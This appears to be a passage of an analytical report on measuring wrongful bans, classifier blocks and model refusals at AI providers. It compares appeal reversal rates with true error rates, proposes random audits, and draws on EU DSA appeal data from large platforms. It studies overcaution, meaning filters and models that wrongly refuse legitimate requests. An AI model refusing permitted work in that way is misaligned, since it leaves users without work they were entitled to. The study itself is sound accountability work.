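Neither Anthropic's hub nor OpenAI's page gives a figure for appeals against single refusals. Anthropic lets approved security users dispute a block, but the hub's figures cover only appeals from banned users. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI listed the measures it regarded as moderation, including account bans, disabled links to shared conversations and removed GPTs. The list did not include refusals inside a private chat.

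Under EU law, companies' reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation as well as counts, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. OpenAI addressed this in the 2024 report by writing that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42 percent on an internal test, which doesn't show how many of its decisions were wrong. OpenAI also wrote that human raters periodically check the systems' outputs, so it may already have the data to estimate an error rate.

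### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In the second half of 2025, 3.3 percent of appeals to Anthropic succeeded. That rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong or how many of the failed appeals deserved to fail.

Let *B* be the number of bans and *e* the share of them that are wrong. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that reviewers grant. If no reversal is itself a mistake, the number of reversals is

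*R* = *B* × *e* × *a* × *s*

Anthropic publishes *R* and *B*, but anyone who wants to calculate *e* has to guess *a* and *s*, and the result depends heavily on those guesses.

| Assumption about wrongly banned users | Error rate, July–December 2025 | Error rate, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them appeal and win | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| 10% appeal, and half of those win | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| They appeal as often as other banned users, and all who appeal win | 3.3% | 10.6% |
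| They appeal as often as other banned users, and half of those who appeal win | 6.5% | 21.1% |

The first row is a minimum, because a provider must have wronged at least as many people as it rightly reinstated. For late 2025, the rows range from 1,700 to about 95,000 wrongly banned accounts. The true figure could be outside this range, since the drop-out in the r/pics trial shows that little is known about wronged users who give up.

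The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the third row. For the two to match, reviewers must never reject a justified appeal, and wrongly and rightly banned users must be equally likely to appeal. If twice as many rightly banned users appealed, the reversal rate would fall by nearly half even though the provider had made just as many mistakes.

A provider can also lower its reversal rate by reviewing appeals badly. If Anthropic's reviewers had granted half as many appeals in late 2025, the rate would have been 1.6 percent, which would look better to anyone who mistakes it for an error rate. A company that rewards managers for a low reversal rate therefore gives them an incentive to reject appeals.

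The formula helps narrow down what changed in 2026. Reversals tripled as a share of bans as well as of appeals. A drop in hopeless appeals from rightly banned users can't explain this, because it would have raised reversals only as a share of appeals. So *e* × *a* × *s* must have tripled, unless reviewers had started to forgive real violations. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, wronged users may have become more likely to appeal, or reviewers may have become better at recognising a justified appeal. All three would produce the same published figures, although the first would be bad news and the last would be good.

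Totals can also hide errors among particular groups. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to spammers who had created them in bulk, and all the reversals concerned the rest. The minimum error rate for those 1.4 million accounts would then be 3 percent instead of 0.37 percent. Nothing suggests this happened, but only a breakdown by the rule applied could exclude it.

### What a random audit would add

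An audit can estimate the error rate without assumptions about which users appeal. The provider selects 1,000 bans at random, whether or not the users appealed, and gives experienced reviewers the whole file and enough time to examine each one.

Suppose they find that 23 of the 1,000 bans, or 2.3 percent, were wrong. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.4 and 3.2 percent. That range excludes the late 2025 rates in the table's first and last rows. A rate of 3.3 percent is just outside the range but still possible.

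The margin of error hardly depends on the total number of bans, so a sample of 1,000 would be about as informative for 11.4 million bans as for 1.45 million. At half an hour per case, auditing the sample would take 500 hours, while reviewing all 52,000 appeals would take 26,000.

The audit also lets us estimate the share of wrongful bans that appeals corrected. If 2.3 percent of 1.45 million bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned about 33,000 accounts and reinstated 1,700 of them. Appeals would have corrected about 5 percent of the errors, or between 4 and 9 percent allowing for the margin of error. This share, *a* × *s* in the formula, is the most direct measure of whether appeals correct errors, and a provider can't calculate it without an independent estimate of *e*.

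A second audit, of 1,000 rejected appeals, can estimate *a* and *s* separately. If 34 of them should have succeeded, about 1,700 of the 50,300 rejections were wrong. Reviewers would then have granted only half of the justified appeals, and about 10 percent of wronged users would have appealed. Perfect reviewers would raise the share of errors corrected from 5 to 10 percent. Getting 40 percent of wronged users to appeal would raise it to 20 percent, even with no improvement in review. A provider with these results should spend on clearer notices and an easier appeal form before spending on better review.

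Audits work less well when errors are very rare. If auditors find no wrongful bans among 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. Measuring a rate of 0.12 percent to within 0.05 percentage points would require a sample of about 18,000 bans.

The auditors' own mistakes also matter more when the error rate is low. If they misjudge 1 percent of the correct bans as wrong, a true error rate of 0.12 percent will look like about 1.1 percent. Having two people judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem.

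Some errors depend on facts outside the file, so the auditors could invite the users in the sample to comment, including those who never appealed. Many won't reply, but the answers would show whether the file is missing facts that would change the result.

A provider can audit classifier blocks in the same way if it keeps the blocked requests. The model's own refusals are harder to sample because they look like any other answer, so an auditor would first have to search ordinary conversations for them. In either audit, a stranger reads the private messages of people who never asked for a review. The provider can remove names and account details. It can also leave out customers whose data it has promised not to keep, but then the error rate won't cover them.

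To find out whether a filter treats some groups worse, the auditor needs a separate sample for each group. If 2 percent of blocked requests are in Russian, a general sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. If a tenth of those 20 were blocked wrongly, the margin of error would be 13 percentage points, which is far too wide for a useful comparison with English.

### Reversal rates on large platforms

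Social networks and online shops reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

The first reports in the EU's harmonised format cover the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up their figures, finds that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1 percent) of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Reversal rates vary widely between services.

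| Service | Complaints | Reversed in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

For the reasons above, the reversal rate isn't very close to an error rate, though the post calls it the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". SHEIN's high rate doesn't mean that nearly all its removals are wrong. More likely, sellers complain when they can fix what was missing, for instance by uploading a safety certificate, and the shop then restores the product.

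YouTube's low rate may partly reflect who complains. In the same six months, YouTube suspended users 1.5 million times for filing "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90 percent of all such suspensions at the very large platforms. Either YouTube receives unusually many unfounded complaints, or it labels complaints unfounded more readily than other platforms do, which would also deter people with a good case.

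The reported numbers are unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the new reports of the eight largest social networks with the 630 million statements of reasons the networks sent to the EU's public database in the same period. They found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, then caught up with a median delay of about a month. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. A common form makes such problems easier to notice, but companies may still count differently.

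Trujillo and colleagues' total also gives a rough idea of how rarely people appeal. Even if all 45.3 million complaints had concerned those 630 million decisions, users would have challenged about 7 percent of them. The real share is probably lower, because some complaints were made to online shops and others came from people who wanted a post removed.

Uploaders dispute claims even less often on Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos, and they usually win. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 0.54 percent of automated claims and 1.13 percent of manual ones, and won over 65 percent of those disputes. *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports that disputes stayed rare the following year and that uploaders still won most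 of them.

The copyright claimant, rather than YouTube, makes the first decision on a dispute. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that claimants have 30 days to drop the claim, uphold it or ask for the video's removal, and that the claim expires if they don't respond. TorrentFreak attributes most of the uploaders' wins to claimants who dropped the claim or missed the deadline. Some of those claims may have been valid but not worth the claimant's time to pursue.

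Content ID also shows that comparing reversal rates can be misleading. Its dispute rates for 2024 imply about 12 million disputes, of which uploaders won nearly 8 million, or about 0.35 percent of all claims. Anthropic's reversals in early 2026 amounted to 0.37 percent of its bans. The two systems reversed almost the same share of their decisions, but Content ID's reversal rate was over 65 percent and Anthropic's was 10.6 percent, because a larger share of Anthropic's bans were appealed unsuccessfully.

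### What outside bodies find

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body whose decisions don't bind the platform, but very few do. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform.

Wins by default can account for much of an overturn rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 on disputes with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. In 72 percent of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content and the user won automatically. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions. Counting defaults as wins raises the overturn rate to 88 percent.

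The 59 percent figure also combines different kinds of disputes. Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post, and the centre sided with them in 63 percent of those cases. It overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 35 percent of the account suspensions.

A suspension is the closest of these to an AI account ban, but the 35 percent figure comes from fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 cases that the centre had authority to decide. Platforms rarely sent it the post that had led to the suspension, and sometimes sent only the user's profile text. They may have been more willing to send the material when they expected to win, in which case the true rate would be higher.

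People experienced with the rules choose stronger cases. The centre upheld 84 percent of the reviewed complaints from digiQ, a Slovak association that reports hate speech, compared with 70 percent of all reviewed complaints about hate speech left online. Organisations that look for clear violations should win more often than average, so their success rate is weak evidence about the platform's typical decision.

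Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, is an extreme example of the same effect. It picks a small number of difficult or important cases from a very large number of appeals, partly to influence Meta's rules. The share of decisions it overturns is therefore not a valid estimate of Meta's error rate, although a single ruling may lead to a change that affects millions of posts.

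Winning a dispute also doesn't mean that the platform corrects its decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. But complainants got the result they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7 percent against Meta's platforms. Counting only the rulings would make the two companies' users look about equally well protected.

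Over a third of User Rights' completed cases ended before any ruling, because the platform read the complainant's explanation and reversed its decision. Some of these users had probably given the same explanation in the internal appeal without anyone considering it. The prospect of an outside ruling may also have made the platform look more carefully.

The experience of these bodies suggests that any outside review of AI bans would require the provider to send the reviewer the conversations behind the ban and report afterwards whether it had reinstated the user. Speed also matters. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, a long time for someone who works with the model every day.

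### Using reversals to correct other decisions

Most wronged users never appeal, so a reversal helps most when the provider uses it to find others with the same problem. After a fault wrongly deactivated some ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI's staff told rvarella that anyone still locked out should open a support ticket. A provider that knows when a fault occurred can search for the affected accounts itself, including those whose owners have given up.

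Suppose a reviewer reverses the block on *import_041.txt* after the poem test shows that the filter reacts to any long encoded passage. The provider retrains the filter, then runs the new version on the blocked requests it has stored. In the illustrative service, a fault that causes 2 percent of the 1,000 wrongful blocks a day would affect 600 requests in a month. Only about 30 of those users would have appealed. Many of the other 570 will have solved their problem some other way by then, but the provider can still tell them that the task will now work.

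A successful appeal should also remove the block from the user's record. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that an automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. A wrongful block that stays on record can therefore contribute to a wrongful ban months later. When Appeals Centre Europe ruled for a suspended TikTok user in Romania, it recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the "strike" against the account.

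The right correction depends on why the appeal succeeded, so the reviewer should record the cause with each reversal.

| Why the appeal succeeded | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| The filter misread the request | Retrain the filter and run it again on stored blocks |
| The user supplied a missing fact | Ask for that fact earlier; leave the filter alone |
| The rule covers the request but should not | Rewrite the rule, then reopen appeals rejected under the old one |
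| A software fault caused the decision | Reverse every decision that the fault affected |
| The reviewer forgave a real violation | Change nothing, and leave the case out of the error count |

Retraining a filter on every successful appeal would be a mistake. If the hospital analyst wins by proving where they work, the filter should not be trained to allow the same request from everyone. Attackers who won appeals could also use the retraining to get more of their requests through.

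A provider should be even more careful about using reversals to move the threshold, because nobody appeals when the model answers a harmful request. If the provider loosened the threshold after every run of reversals, it would keep reacting to mistaken refusals without seeing the harmful requests that the model answered. Social networks have this problem to a lesser degree, since their users also report harmful posts that stay online.

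Random samples of blocks are a better guide. In the earlier example, a missed attack was 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, so the provider blocked every request with at least a 1 percent probability of being harmful. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests that the filter had scored between 1 and 2 percent contains only one harmful request. The filter's scores in this range are then too high by a factor of roughly ten or more. Even allowing for sampling error, the true share of harmful requests is below 1 percent, so by the provider's own standard these requests should be allowed.

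Checking the allowed requests takes more effort. The earlier filter missed ten harmful requests among the almost 990,000 it allowed, so a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. The auditor has to oversample requests that scored just below the threshold and correct for the oversampling when estimating the total number of misses. Tests with known attacks can also help, although real attackers may use methods the testers haven't thought of.

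The provider can still use appeals to decide what to audit. A sudden rise in reversals for one category or classifier version is a good reason to audit it at once, even though the rise doesn't measure how many errors there are. The provider should repeat the audit after the repair, because a fall in reversals could mean either that the filter has improved or that users have stopped appealing.

### Measures an auditor could demand

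Independent auditors will soon examine part of ChatGPT. The European Commission requires very large search engines to undergo an audit at least once a year and to publish transparency reports every six months, the first within six months of designation. ChatGPT's first report is due by the end of February 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe these duties as covering ChatGPT's search function, so the audits and reports may leave out most refusals in ordinary chats. Other providers could commission an audit voluntarily.

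An auditor who wants to know whether appeals work should ask for:

- the number of blocks, downgrades and bans, by rule and by language, with warnings counted separately;
- the error rate in a random sample of each, with the margin of error;
- the share of wrongful decisions that appeals corrected;
- the share of rejected appeals that should have succeeded, from a second random sample;
- the time from the decision until the user regained access, with a separate count of reversals that never took effect;
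- the number of other users whose cases the provider corrected after finding a fault;
- an estimate of how many harmful requests got through, before and after each change to a threshold.

This list omits the reversal rate because the provider can improve it by discouraging or rejecting good appeals. The other figures are harder to manipulate, as long as the auditor draws the samples. A provider that chose its own 1,000 cases could leave out the categories where it expected to do badly. The auditor should also read the original request before the provider's explanation, since auditors may defer to a confidently worded one, as reviewers do.
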